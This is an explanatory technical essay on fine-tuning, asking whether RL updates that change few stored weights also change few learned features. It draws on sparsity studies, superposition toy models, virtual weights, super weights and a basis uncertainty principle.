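# Sparse weight changes and sparse feature changes in fine-tuning

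## What does it mean to call a fine-tuning update sparse?

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, mostly multiplications of a vector by a matrix. The entries of the matrices are the network's weights. Training sets the weights, which then stay fixed while the network is in use. The vectors that pass from one matrix to the next are its activations, which depend on the input. A large language model is a neural network with billions of weights. It takes in text and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or piece of a word).

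Developers usually train such a model in stages. During pretraining, it learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning then continues the training on a smaller scale so that the model learns, for example, to follow instructions or solve mathematics problems. Supervised fine-tuning uses prompts paired with reference answers and adjusts the weights to make those answers more probable. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually works without reference answers. The model generates several answers, a scoring procedure gives each one a reward, and training makes the high-reward answers more probable. For mathematics and code, the scoring procedure can be a program that checks the final result or runs tests, and researchers call this RL with verifiable rewards.

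The fine-tuning update to a weight matrix is ΔW = W₁ − W₀, where W₀ is the matrix before fine-tuning and W₁ is the matrix afterwards. The update to all of a network's weights is written Δθ. Researchers who merge several fine-tuned models into one, including Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) in *Sparsity Curse*, call this difference a task vector. Because W₁x = W₀x + ΔWx, the term ΔWx is the entire change that fine-tuning makes to the matrix's output for an activation vector x. RL often starts from a model that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, in which case W₀ comes from that intermediate model.

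### Sparse in weights, sparse in features

A sparse vector or matrix consists mostly of zeros. How many zeros it has depends on the basis, which is the set of axes used to write it down. For example, the vector (1, 1) has no zeros in the usual horizontal and vertical axes, but if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees so that one runs along the vector, the same vector becomes (√2, 0).

A model file stores every matrix in one basis, the weight basis, which has one direction for each stored number. Each stored number is a weight coordinate. The coordinate sparsity of an update is the share of weight coordinates that it leaves unchanged. For a model with n weights, this is 1 − ‖θ₁ − θ₀‖₀ / n, where θ₀ and θ₁ are the weights before and after fine-tuning and ‖·‖₀ counts the nonzero entries. If fine-tuning changes 2 of the 16 numbers in a 4 × 4 matrix, the update has a coordinate sparsity of 14/16, or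 87.5%, even if the fine-tuned matrix contains no zeros.

An update can also be small in rank, which is the number of independent directions on which a matrix acts. A 4 × 4 update with 0.1 in every position has zero coordinate sparsity, but its rank is one because its output always points along (1, 1, 1, 1) for any input. A 4 × 4 update with 0.1 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere is 75% sparse but has the full rank of four.

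None of this refers to what the network represents. Much work on interpreting networks starts from the hypothesis that a property of the input or output, such as "is written in French", corresponds to a direction in activation space. Such a direction is called a feature. Under this hypothesis, an activation vector is a sum, h = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, where dᵢ is the direction of feature i and the number fᵢ is its value on the current input.

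An m-dimensional space has at most m mutually perpendicular directions. A network that represents more than m features in that space must let some of their directions overlap, which is called superposition. For example, three features in a plane can have directions 120 degrees apart. Measuring how far an activation vector extends along one of these directions also picks up −0.5 times the value of each of the other two features, because the cosine of 120 degrees is −0.5. This unwanted contribution is called interference, and it does little damage as long as the features are rarely active together.

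In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) add to this definition the condition that some decoder of a specified kind can still recover each overlapping feature to a stated accuracy. They also caution against inferring superposition from single neurons (individual coordinates of an activation vector). A neuron may respond to several unrelated properties because features overlap, but it may also do so because orthogonal features don't line up with the neuron axes.

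An update has feature-level sparsity if it changes only a few features, or a few of the connections between features, by more than a stated threshold. For example, an update might alter how a model handles French and shift every other feature by less than 1%. The definition needs a threshold because, when feature directions overlap, an update rarely leaves any feature exactly as it was.

Anyone with the model files from before and after fine-tuning can compute coordinate sparsity by subtracting one set of weights from the other and counting the weights that changed. Feature-level sparsity is a count of changed features instead, so computing it requires knowing what the features are, and nobody has a complete list of them for any large language model.

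### The finding that RL changes few weights

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared publicly released models from before and after fine-tuning. It found that RL left most of the weights unchanged, even though RL can alter a model's abilities a good deal and takes a lot of computation. Across ten models and seven training algorithms, between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights stayed the same. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15% unchanged in the three models where the paper made the same comparison. DeepSeek-R1-Zero went through more than 8,000 RL steps directly from its pretrained base, and 86.0% of its weights were still unchanged.

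Nearly every weight matrix in every layer had a similar share of changed entries, except for the small normalization layers, which hardly changed. The updates were also close to full rank. In the four models for which Mukherjee and colleagues report it, the average rank of an update matrix was 99.2 to 99.8% of the maximum. A matrix can be both sparse and full rank, like the diagonal matrix above.

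Further experiments by Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that the training data matter more than whether the method is classed as RL. Supervised fine-tuning left 91.2% of the weights unchanged in one model when it used answers that the model had generated and a filter had approved. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers and which they class as RL, left only 6.8% unchanged when the answers were far from what the model would have written. They conjecture that the weights need little adjustment when the model already assigns a high probability to the training text. Explicit penalties for diverging from the original model made almost no difference, with 69.8% of weights unchanged with a penalty and 68.8% without.

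They then tested whether training only the weights that had changed would be enough. After a full training run, they recorded which weights had changed, went back to the starting model, froze all the others, and repeated the training on the same data with the same settings. They did this for DPO and for PRIME, an RL method that generates fresh answers throughout training and rewards intermediate steps. The restricted models did at least as well as the fully trained ones, with average accuracy over five benchmarks of 41.9% against 40.3% for DPO, and accuracy on 500 competition mathematics problems of 72.2% against 69.8% for PRIME. These differences may be noise, but freezing most of the network clearly didn't do much harm.

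Mukherjee and colleagues also report that the restricted and full runs ended at nearly the same weights. The two runs matched on 94.0% of weights for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME, to within a tolerance of 10⁻⁵. These figures include the frozen weights, which match by construction. If these runs were about as sparse as the published DPO and PRIME models (81.4% and 77.0%), then about two thirds of the trained weights matched for DPO and three fifths for PRIME. At a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ every weight matched, but this is a weak test because many weights would also match their own starting values. The peak learning rate for the language model was 5 × 10⁻⁷, and a weight that moved by that amount at each step would need about 200 steps in a single direction to travel 10⁻⁴.

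In a later study from the same group, *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher*, Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng (2026) note that the subset of weights that supports learning "need not be unique". Before any RL, they chose which weights of a 1.7-billion-parameter model to train by estimating how sensitive the model's output was to each one. Training only the top 0.1% of weights recovered about 85% of the improvement from full training on a mathematics benchmark, and training the top 5% recovered about 99%.

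### How the count depends on the test

Whether a small change to a weight is counted can depend on the weight's size. The models that Mukherjee and colleagues compared store their weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format with only two to three significant decimal digits. The gap between neighbouring bfloat16 numbers grows with their size. For a weight between about 0.008 and 0.016, the gap is about 6 × 10⁻⁵, so any change in the stored value exceeds a tolerance of 10⁻⁵ and is counted. For a weight between about 0.001 and 0.002, the gap is about 8 × 10⁻⁶, so the weight can move to the next available number and still count as unchanged.

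Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, point out that a weight that doubles from 10⁻⁶ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ has moved by about 134 gaps, yet a fixed tolerance of 10⁻⁵ counts it as unchanged. They instead used a relative tolerance, which counts a weight as unchanged only if the difference is at most one thousandth of the larger of the two values. For bfloat16, this is the same as requiring the two stored numbers to be identical. On this stricter test, RL left 36 to 92% of the weights unchanged in twelve models, and supervised fine-tuning left 0.6 to 18.8% unchanged in three models.

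Most of these models were newer than those in the earlier study, so the lower figures reflect a different sample as well as a different test. The table below isolates the effect of the test by holding the model fixed. For the first four models, Mukherjee and colleagues repeated their count with a much smaller tolerance, 10⁻⁸. For the last two, the left-hand figure comes from Wu and colleagues, who used the fixed tolerance, and the right-hand figure from Zhu and colleagues.

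| Model after RL | Unchanged, tolerance 10⁻⁵ | Unchanged, stricter test |
|---|---|---|
| Eurus-7B-KTO | 96.0% | 71.8% |
| Tulu-3-8B-DPO | 81.4% | 76.0% |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B | 80.8% | 52.5% |
| DeepSeekMath-7B-RL | 68.5% | 68.1% |
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 77.4% | 53.8% |
| DeepCoder-1.5B | 70.3% | 45.5% |

The correction ranges from almost nothing to more than 28 percentage points, and the tolerance accounts for a good part of the highest figure in the original range. RL updates are still sparser than supervised fine-tuning updates in most comparisons, but Wu and colleagues list one supervised model with 60.4% of its weights unchanged and one RL model with only 46.5%, both at the looser tolerance.

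A larger threshold lowers the count of changed weights. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of RL training, counts a weight as changed only if it moved by more than 1% of the standard deviation of the original weights in its matrix. By that criterion, 200 steps of RL on a 14-billion-parameter model changed 0.00% of the weights, leaving no "subnetwork" of changed weights. Number format also affects the count. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99% of weights received a non-zero gradient at each RL step, but about 99% kept the same value once rounded to bfloat16.

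### From few weights to few functions

The numbers so far describe stored values in two files. Several researchers also describe what the network does with those values. Mukherjee and colleagues write that RL concentrates optimization on "a small and consistently active subnetwork", with the remaining parameters "effectively inert". Wu and colleagues write that the updates fall on "a few key neurons", and that models trained separately by RL acquire different "orthogonal circuit shortcuts" for the same task. A circuit is a connected set of network parts that together carry out some computation. These interpretations may be correct, but they are claims about function, and the evidence for them is mostly about stored values.

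In the phrase "consistently active", "active" means that a weight changes during training. When the finished model answers a question, the unchanged weights take part in the computation too. In the PRIME run, about 20% of the weights kept changing and ended up different, about 8% moved and then returned, and about 72% never registered a change. Two DPO runs that differed only in their random seed shared about 60% of their changed positions, against 37% by chance. These results are decent evidence that training makes its changes in regular places. "Inert" is harder to defend, even as a description of training, because Miahi and Belilovsky measured dense gradients. Zhu and colleagues call the sparsity a "superficial artifact" of a steadier tendency, set by the pretrained model, for training to update some regions of the weight matrices more strongly than others.

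The evidence for the phrase about key neurons is weaker. Wu and colleagues base it on a plot of coordinate sparsity by layer and on other researchers' work on activation strength. In their plot, the share of weights that changed is roughly constant through the middle layers, which does not identify any particular neuron. The rank measurements are also evidence against reading the phrase literally. An update confined to the incoming weights of 50 neurons changes only 50 rows of its matrix, so its rank cannot exceed 50. The matrices in these models have thousands of rows and columns, and the updates that Mukherjee and colleagues examined reached more than 99% of the maximum rank. An RL update with a rank that high must change the weights of thousands of neurons, but Mukherjee and colleagues examined different models, so their results do not directly refute the phrase.

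The evidence for orthogonal shortcuts is that the updates of two RL-trained models, compared layer by layer, have a cosine similarity close to zero. In one such pair of 7-billion-parameter models, 11.5% of the weights changed in both models, and about half of those (5.6% of all weights) moved in opposite directions. Two unrelated updates would also agree on about half the signs. The two models' updates therefore have little in common coordinate by coordinate, but a cosine between weight updates cannot show whether the computations they produce are similar.

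Wu and colleagues do have behavioural evidence from model merging, which combines separately trained models by arithmetic on their weights. Averaging two supervised models gave 71.9% accuracy on a mathematics benchmark, above the parents' mean of 58.5%. Averaging the two RL models just described gave 63.0%, below their parents' mean of 76.3%, even though sparse updates have fewer opportunities to collide. In another case, a mathematics model and a coding model had moved only 1.9% of all weights in opposite directions. They solved 32.9% and 36.6% of a set of programming problems, but the model made by averaging them solved 15.2%. Averaging also halves any change that only one parent made, which could account for some of the loss. Even so, a low rate of collision between weights was a poor predictor of how the merged model would behave.

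All these readings rely on the inference that if fine-tuning changed few weights, it changed few of the things the network does. The inference would be sound if each weight coordinate belonged to one function, or at least to very few. The sparsity counts don't establish this, and there is some reason to doubt it. Zhu and colleagues rewrote layers in a different basis without altering the network's outputs, and found that the overlap between runs in those layers fell to chance. In terms of the definitions above, the claim to test is that an update with high coordinate sparsity also has high feature-level sparsity.

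## Why can a change to a few weights alter many features?

In what follows, every feature direction has length one. If only one feature is active in the input to a weight matrix W, with direction f and value 1, the output is Wf. The amount of an output feature with direction g in Wf is the component of Wf along g, which is gᵀWf. This number is the virtual weight from f to g. It is the strength of the connection between two features, whereas a stored weight is the strength of the connection between two coordinates. A model file doesn't contain virtual weights, so we have to calculate them from W and the feature directions.

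Fine-tuning replaces W with W + ΔW, so the virtual weight from f to g changes by

gᵀΔWf = Σ g_a · ΔW_ab · f_b,

where the sum runs over every row a and every column b. If fine-tuning changes only one weight, in row a and column b, by an amount ε, then all the other terms are zero and the change is

ε · g_a · f_b.

Here g_a is the a-th entry of the output feature's direction and f_b is the b-th entry of the input feature's direction. The product is zero only if one of those entries is zero. Changing one weight therefore alters the connection between every input feature with a non-zero entry at b and every output feature with a non-zero entry at a. If 500 input features and 300 output features have such entries, changing one weight alters 150,000 virtual weights.

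Changing one weight alters exactly one virtual weight only if exactly one input feature has a non-zero entry at b and exactly one output feature has a non-zero entry at a. This happens when each feature lies along its own coordinate axis.

### From one matrix to a whole network

In a deep network, a changed weight affects features many layers later, and there are nonlinear operations on the way. The usual tool is a first-order approximation. Let s be the value of some feature on a given input, and let θᵢ stand for each of the network's weights. For a small update,

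Δs ≈ Σ (∂s/∂θᵢ) · Δθᵢ.

The derivative ∂s/∂θᵢ is the rate at which the feature's value changes as weight i changes, so the right-hand side is the gradient of s with respect to the weights, multiplied by the update. For a single weight in row a and column b of some matrix, the chain rule gives

Δs ≈ ε · δ_a · x_b,

where x_b is the value in coordinate b of the matrix's input, and δ_a is the sensitivity of the feature to coordinate a of the matrix's output. For a single matrix with f as its input, x_b is f_b and δ_a is g_a, so the formula reduces to the virtual-weight rule and is exact. In a deep network both factors depend on the text that the model is processing, and the same changed weight can matter a great deal on one prompt and not at all on another.

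The approximation fails when the update is large enough to change the gradient. The ReLU, the most common nonlinear operation in simple networks, replaces negative numbers with zero. A neuron whose total input is −0.1 outputs zero, and its gradient is also zero. If fine-tuning raises its total input by 0.3, the approximation predicts no change, but the output rises to 0.2.

Saturation causes a similar error. Suppose a model is choosing between two tokens, and one token's logit (the raw score that the model converts into a probability) is 6 higher than the other's. The higher-scoring token has a probability of 99.75%, where the probability curve is so flat that the first-order formula predicts a loss of about 1.5 percentage points if the lead disappears. The true loss is almost 50 points, because the two tokens become equally likely.

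Changes to two layers can also multiply. If a signal passes through two weights of 0.1 and both rise to 0.2, their product goes from 0.01 to 0.04, whereas the first-order formula gives 0.03. RL moves individual weights very little, which makes the approximation more accurate, but millions of small changes can still combine to push a neuron across its threshold.

### Four features in four dimensions

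Take a 4 × 4 matrix whose inputs and outputs both use these four features:

u₁ = ½(1, 1, 1, 1)
u₂ = ½(1, −1, 1, −1)
u₃ = ½(1, 1, −1, −1)
u₄ = ½(1, −1, −1, 1)

The feature directions are mutually perpendicular, so there is no superposition and no interference. Suppose the matrix doubles each of them. Its virtual weights are then 2 from each feature to itself and 0 between different features.

Adding 0.4 to the weight in row 2, column 3 changes each of the 16 virtual weights by 0.1, up or down, because every entry of every feature is +½ or −½ and 0.4 × ½ × ½ = 0.1. In general, adding ε changes each virtual weight by ±ε/4. An input of u₁ alone used to produce 2u₁ and now produces 2.1u₁ − 0.1u₂ + 0.1u₃ − 0.1u₄. The update leaves 15 of the 16 weights unchanged, a coordinate sparsity of 93.75%, but alters every connection between features.

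A change to a few weights can alter many features only because the features don't line up with the axes. If we rotate the axes until each feature lies along one of them, and rewrite the matrix to match, each stored number becomes one virtual weight, so changing it changes one connection. The original update still changes all 16 connections after the rotation, but it now also changes all 16 stored numbers, so the two counts match.

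### Five features in a plane

With more features than dimensions, the mismatch is harder to remove. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a small network to store five features of differing importance in two dimensions and recover them with a ReLU. When the features were usually active, the network stored only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, spaced 72 degrees apart.

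Suppose a 2 × 2 matrix has five such features as its inputs and five as its outputs, with the first feature of each set along the horizontal axis. Their horizontal entries are 1, 0.309, −0.809, −0.809 and 0.309. If fine-tuning changes the top-left weight by ε, the 25 virtual weights change by the following multiples of ε:

| Output feature | from 0° | from 72° | from 144° | from 216° | from 288° |
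|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1.000 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| 72° | 0.309 | 0.095 | −0.250 | −0.250 | 0.095 |
| 144° | −0.809 | −0.250 | 0.655 | 0.655 | −0.250 |
| 216° | −0.809 | −0.250 | 0.655 | 0.655 | −0.250 |
| 288° | 0.309 | 0.095 | −0.250 | −0.250 | 0.095 |

All 25 virtual weights change, and the largest change is more than ten times the smallest. Changing the bottom-right weight alters only 16 of them, because the feature at 0° has no vertical component.

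Whichever rotation we choose, changing one weight alters at least 16 (4 × 4) of the 25 virtual weights. This is because an axis in the plane can be perpendicular to at most one of the five features, so at least four input features and four output features have a non-zero entry on any axis. The matrix stores only four numbers, and these determine all 25 virtual weights, so we can't set the virtual weights independently. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, call this weight superposition: if the layers on both sides of a matrix hold overlapping features, the connections between those features have to overlap as well.

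The four-feature network and the pentagon look similar from the stored weights alone, because changing one weight can alter every connection in either of them. A better set of axes is enough to fix the problem when features are misaligned, but when they are in superposition, any useful description of the update needs more directions than the matrix has coordinates.

### Shared neurons in trained networks

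These two hand-worked examples don't prove anything about language models. The first evidence from trained networks is that many neurons respond to several unrelated features. Elhage and colleagues report that some neurons in vision models match a single clean feature, but that this seems rare in large language models. If a neuron responds to five features, each feature's direction has a non-zero entry at that neuron's coordinate, so changing a weight there can affect all five. But misaligned features also produce such neurons, so we can't use this evidence to tell which of the two examples a language model resembles.

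In *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*, Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) tested whether sharing weights between features lowers accuracy. They trained small networks to evaluate a logical formula with eight clauses, each of which is true when four particular inputs are all on. A neuron that detects two clauses has only one outgoing weight for both, so changing that weight alters the network's response to both. A network with eight neurons reached 78.7% accuracy. Kong and colleagues then split each neuron into two, dividing its weights between the halves to keep the number of non-zero weights the same, and continued training. Accuracy reached 99.4% when they kept each clause's inputs together and 88.7% when they divided the inputs at random.

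Splitting neurons at random reduces collisions because two clauses collide in a neuron only if all eight of their inputs connect to it. When each half keeps a random half of the inputs, the probability that it keeps all eight is 1 in 256. There are twice as many neurons, so the expected number of collisions falls by a factor of 128. Wider networks with the same number of non-zero weights also did better on image classification. These networks were all small, and none was a transformer, the type used for language models. Still, separating the features should not have helped this much if shared neurons had done no harm.

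### Computing with shared neurons

A network has to compute with overlapping features as well as store them. *Compressed Computation* (2025) separates two reasons why that computation shares resources. The features may already overlap when they arrive, and the network may have too few neurons and weights for all the operations it must perform.

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, worked out how one set of neurons can compute many functions. The input in their task is m features, each either 0 or 1, with only a few equal to 1 at any time. For every pair of features, the network must compute whether both are 1, an operation called AND. The obvious design gives each pair its own neuron, which computes ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1). This is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. With 1,000 features, this design needs 499,500 neurons, one for each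 pair.

The alternative connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with a weight of 1 for each, and subtracts 1 from the total. Each neuron then fires whenever at least two features in its subset are on. Averaging all the neurons whose subsets contain both features of a pair approximates the AND of that pair. Other features sometimes make some of those neurons fire, but the error in the average stays small because few features are on at once. Hänni and colleagues prove that for a fixed error and a fixed limit on active features, the required number of neurons grows only as a power of the logarithm of m. If the input features are in superposition, the network needs more neurons than that, but still fewer than m once m is large.

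Suppose this design has 1,000 features and 8,000 neurons, and each neuron connects to 50 features. Each neuron then covers 1,225 pairs, and about 20 neurons cover each pair. If we raise one input weight from 1 to 1.2, the neuron outputs 1.2 instead of 1 whenever that weight's feature and one other feature in the subset are on. All 1,225 readings that use the neuron rise by 0.2/20, or 0.01. With a separate neuron for each pair, the same change would raise one reading by 0.2 and leave the other 499,499 unchanged.

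Hänni and colleagues also prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights contains a readable AND for every pair before any training. In their proof, every neuron contributes to the reading for every pair, with a plus or minus sign, so changing one weight can affect all of the readings. Hänni and colleagues take their result as a sign that real networks may well compute this way. However, the proof shows only that the ANDs can be read out, and a later layer may never do so.

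If a network uses more features than it has neurons, some neurons must take part in more than one feature, as Adler and Shavit (2024) point out in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*. There is also a limit to how many features can share a given number of neurons. According to Shi and colleagues' summary of the paper's main result, for certain families of logical tasks, a fixed-depth network that can compute every task in the family needs more width than a layer that only stores the answers.

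### Super weights

The clearest case of one weight affecting a whole language model comes from work on compression. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set one of the roughly seven billion weights in the language model Llama-7B to zero. Average accuracy on a set of standard tests fell from 70.1% to 35.1%, and perplexity on a sample of Wikipedia text rose from 5.7 to 1,211. (Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text. A value of 5.7 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 5.7 equally likely tokens.) When they instead removed the 7,000 largest other weights, accuracy fell only to 69.2% and perplexity rose only to 6.1. They called the single weight a super weight and found between one and six of them in each model they examined.

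The formula ε · δ_a · x_b helps to explain why this weight matters so much. A transformer carries its activations from layer to layer in a vector called the residual stream, to which each block adds its output. The super weight is in the third layer, in the matrix that carries the output of a block of neurons back to the residual stream. Its input, x_b, is exceptionally large, and the weight amplifies it. This produces an enormous activation in one coordinate of the residual stream, which stays the same size through all the later layers, whatever the prompt. Removing a weight altogether is too large a change for the first-order formula to give the right number, but the weight affects so much of the network because its input is large and all the later layers receive its output.

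Removing the super weight reduced that activation by 75%. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but restored the activation by hand, they recovered about 42% of the lost accuracy, so much of the damage must have other causes. Removing the weight also had a very general effect on the output. The probability of "the" roughly doubled, that of a full stop rose about fivefold and that of a comma about tenfold, while words that carry meaning became less likely. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model predicted "cold" with a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its top prediction was "the", at 9.0%.

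This result came from deleting a weight, and fine-tuning rarely changes one weight so drastically. Two instruction-tuned models that Yu and colleagues checked had their super weights at the same coordinates as the pretrained originals. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) tried a test more relevant to fine-tuning, which was to train such weights. They used OLMo-1B, which has 1.28 billion weights and correctly answered 60.65% of a set of four-option science questions before any fine-tuning. They trained between 100 and 8,192 weights that they describe as super weights and froze everything else. Accuracy fell to between 25% and 26%, about what guessing would give. Loss on the training data fell, while perplexity on other text rose sharply.

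They then trained 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same kind of matrix, excluding the super weights. Accuracy rose slightly, to 64.18%. Both updates left more than 99.999% of the model's weights unchanged, but only the first wrecked the model, so the number of changed weights did not predict the effect.

The experiment is weaker as evidence about super weights. Yu and colleagues list only two for OLMo-1B, so almost all of the 4,096 weights in the set must be other weights. Subramanian and colleagues say in one part of the paper that they chose the weights by size, and in another that they used the 2024 method, which looks for spikes in the activations. They compared these weights with random ones in only one run of one model. They also used a single learning rate throughout, so we don't know whether the large weights would have tolerated smaller steps. They propose that large changes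 to isolated weights break relationships the network depends on, because the surrounding weights stay frozen. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't establish it.

The same paper repeated the deletion test. Zeroing the weights at the coordinates from the 2024 study ruined predictions in all five models tried, with perplexity in OLMo-1B rising from 13 to about 48,000. In five other models, zeroing the two largest weights did essentially nothing. Subramanian and colleagues present this as evidence that the phenomenon isn't universal, but the evidence is limited because the 2024 study had already found that size is a poor way to identify a super weight, and nobody looked for activation spikes in those five models.

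### Slight changes and material changes

So far the count has included any change that isn't exactly zero, and most of those changes may be far too small to matter.

A weight matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, a realistic size for a language model, can have 4,096 orthogonal features on each side, with every entry of each feature vector equal to +1/64 or −1/64. Changing one weight by ε then alters all 16.8 million virtual weights, but each by only ε/4,096. However the orthogonal features are oriented, the squares of the changes add up to ε², so at most 100 virtual weights can change by ε/10 or more. Changing a single weight can therefore alter every connection slightly or a few connections noticeably, but it can't alter every connection noticeably unless ε is large or something later in the network amplifies the result, as happens with a super weight.

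But fine-tuning changes many weights at once, so the small effects can add up. Suppose it changes a random 20% of the weights in this matrix by ε each, with random signs. A typical virtual weight then changes by about 0.45ε, compared with ε if every weight had changed. A coordinate sparsity of 80% therefore roughly halves the typical change, but the change is still spread over all 16.8 million connections.

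Feature-level sparsity depends heavily on the signs of the weight changes. If the same 20% of weights change by the same ε, but each sign is chosen to match the sign of g_a · f_b for one particular pair of features, the small contributions to that connection all have the same sign. Its virtual weight then changes by about 820ε, while the others typically change by about 0.4ε. This update changes the same weights as the earlier one, so its coordinate sparsity is identical. But it is very sparse at the feature level as long as the threshold lies between 0.4ε and 820ε, whereas the earlier update has almost no feature-level sparsity.

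Overlapping features can also all depend substantially on the same weight. Olah and colleagues give a minimal example in which two features point in opposite directions along one dimension, and the network has to double both. A single weight of 2 doubles them both. If fine-tuning raises that weight to 2.2, both features come out 10% too large.

Finding out which changes matter in a trained model requires measuring their effect on its output. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, did this for a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million stored parameters. They calculated all of the virtual weights, about 331 million, among the model's tokens, its positions and 4,096 features from a learned dictionary. In the matrix that produces the logits, tokens lie along the axes, so each stored weight contributes to the logit of just one token. It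 still contributes to nearly all of the roughly 30,000 virtual weights that lead to that token.

Many of those virtual weights were unimportant. Turner and colleagues estimated how much each one affected the model's predictions, using a second-order formula partly because of the saturation problem described above. Removing the 70% with the least estimated effect raised the loss by about 0.01 nats (the unit for a loss calculated with natural logarithms), which is around 0.3% of the model's final training loss of about 3.33. Removing 85% raised it by less than 0.1 nats.

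A large virtual weight can also have little effect on the model's output. The largest direct connection from the token "IN" favoured "utions" as the next token, a continuation that never occurs in the training data. Other paths through the network reliably overrode this connection, so its effect on the predictions was about a thousandth that of the most important connections from "IN". The list of features that an update changes could therefore be quite different depending on whether the threshold applies to virtual weights or to the model's output.

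The important virtual weights still outnumber the stored parameters. From a random sample, Turner and colleagues estimated that keeping 90% of the total benefit to the loss would take about 2.4% of the virtual weights, or about 8 million, which is nearly three for every parameter in the original model. They also note that removing one virtual weight doesn't correspond to any edit of the stored parameters, so this figure doesn't measure how many features a particular fine-tuning update would materially change. It does imply that, even ignoring the negligible connections, there are too few stored weights for each important connection to have its own.

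## How can a change to nearly every weight alter only one feature?

Suppose we want to strengthen the connection from an input feature f to an output feature g and leave every other connection alone. We can do this by adding the matrix

ΔW = ε · g · fᵀ

to W. The entry in row a and column b is ε · g_a · f_b, so the update changes every weight for which neither g_a nor f_b is zero. Its rank is one. For an activation vector x, the output changes by ε · g · (fᵀx). In other words, the update measures how far x extends along f, the read direction, and adds that multiple of εg, where g is the write direction.

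The virtual weight from any input feature f′ to any output feature g′ changes by

g′ᵀΔWf′ = ε · (g′ᵀg) · (fᵀf′).

If the features on each side are mutually perpendicular, at least one of the two inner products is zero for every pair of features except f and g. Only the virtual weight between f and g changes, and it changes by ε.

With the four features in four dimensions, connecting u₂ to u₃ with ε = 0.4 means adding these rows to the matrix:

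row 1: (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1)
row 2: (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1)
row 3: (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1)
row 4: (−0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1)

All 16 weights change, so the coordinate sparsity is zero. The output for u₂ changes from 2u₂ to 2u₂ + 0.4u₃, while the outputs for u₁, u₃ and u₄ stay the same. By contrast, adding 0.4 to a single weight changes the outputs for several features.

A plain gradient step on one token produces a matrix of this kind. By the same chain rule as before, with δ now measuring the sensitivity of the training loss, the step is a multiple of δxᵀ, which has rank one and usually changes almost every weight. It rarely isolates one connection, because x is normally a mixture of several features. A full fine-tuning run adds up steps from many tokens, and most optimizers rescale each weight's step separately, which breaks the rank-one form. Still, we can't conclude from the density of supervised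 fine-tuning updates that they change most of the features.

### A limit on being sparse in two bases

An update can be sparse in the weight basis or in the feature basis, but there is a limit on how sparse it can be in both. The mathematics comes from signal processing. *Uncertainty Relations and Sparse Signal Recovery* (Riegler and Bölcskei, 2018) starts with Donoho and Stark's 1989 work on signals and their frequencies. For example, a click that lasts a single moment contains every frequency, and a tone with only one frequency lasts throughout the recording. For a signal with N samples, the number of non-zero samples times the number of non-zero frequencies is at least N.

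Elad and Bruckstein (2002), in *A Generalized Uncertainty Principle and Sparse Representation in Pairs of Bases*, proved a version for any two orthonormal bases, meaning bases made of mutually perpendicular vectors of length one. If a non-zero vector has n₁ non-zero coefficients in one basis and n₂ in the other, then

n₁ · n₂ ≥ 1/μ²,

where μ is the largest overlap (the absolute value of the inner product) between a vector in one basis and a vector in the other.

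The proof starts by scaling the vector to length one, so the squares of its coefficients add up to 1 in either basis. Each coefficient in the second basis is a sum of n₁ terms, and each term is a coefficient from the first basis multiplied by an overlap of at most μ. Because the squares of the n₁ coefficients from the first basis add up to 1, their absolute values add up to at most √n₁, so no coefficient in the second basis can exceed μ√n₁ in absolute value. The squares of the n₂ non-zero coefficients in the second basis therefore add up to at most n₂ · μ² · n₁. Since that sum is 1, n₂ · μ² · n₁ must be at least 1.

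To apply this to a 4 × 4 update, we treat the matrix as a vector of 16 numbers. The weight basis has one direction for each stored number. The feature basis consists of the 16 matrices uᵢuⱼᵀ, and the coefficients of an update in this basis are the changes in the virtual weights. Every entry of every uᵢuⱼᵀ is +¼ or −¼, so μ is ¼ and the product of the two counts must be at least 16. Three updates of equal overall size meet this limit exactly:

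| Update | Weights changed | Virtual weights changed |
|---|---|---|
| Add 0.4 to one weight | 1 | 16 |
| Add 0.2 to every weight in one row | 4 | 4 |
| Add 0.4 · u₃ · u₂ᵀ | 16 | 1 |

These four features are as poorly aligned with the axes as features can be. Elad and Bruckstein point out that the squares of the N² overlaps between two bases of N vectors add up to N, so the largest overlap, μ, must be at least 1/√N. Here N is 16, so μ is at least ¼. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, N is about 16.8 million and the smallest possible μ is 1/4,096. At that value, the product of the two counts must be at least 16.8 million.

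The inequality barely constrains the updates that RL produces. If an update changes 20% of the weights in such a matrix, it must change at least five virtual weights. An update that changes 4% of the weights, like the sparsest one in the study by Mukherjee and colleagues, must change at least 25. The inequality forces an update to spread across many features only when it changes a tiny share of the weights. The inequality is also weak if even one input feature and one output feature each lie on an axis, because μ is then 1 and each count only has to be at least one.

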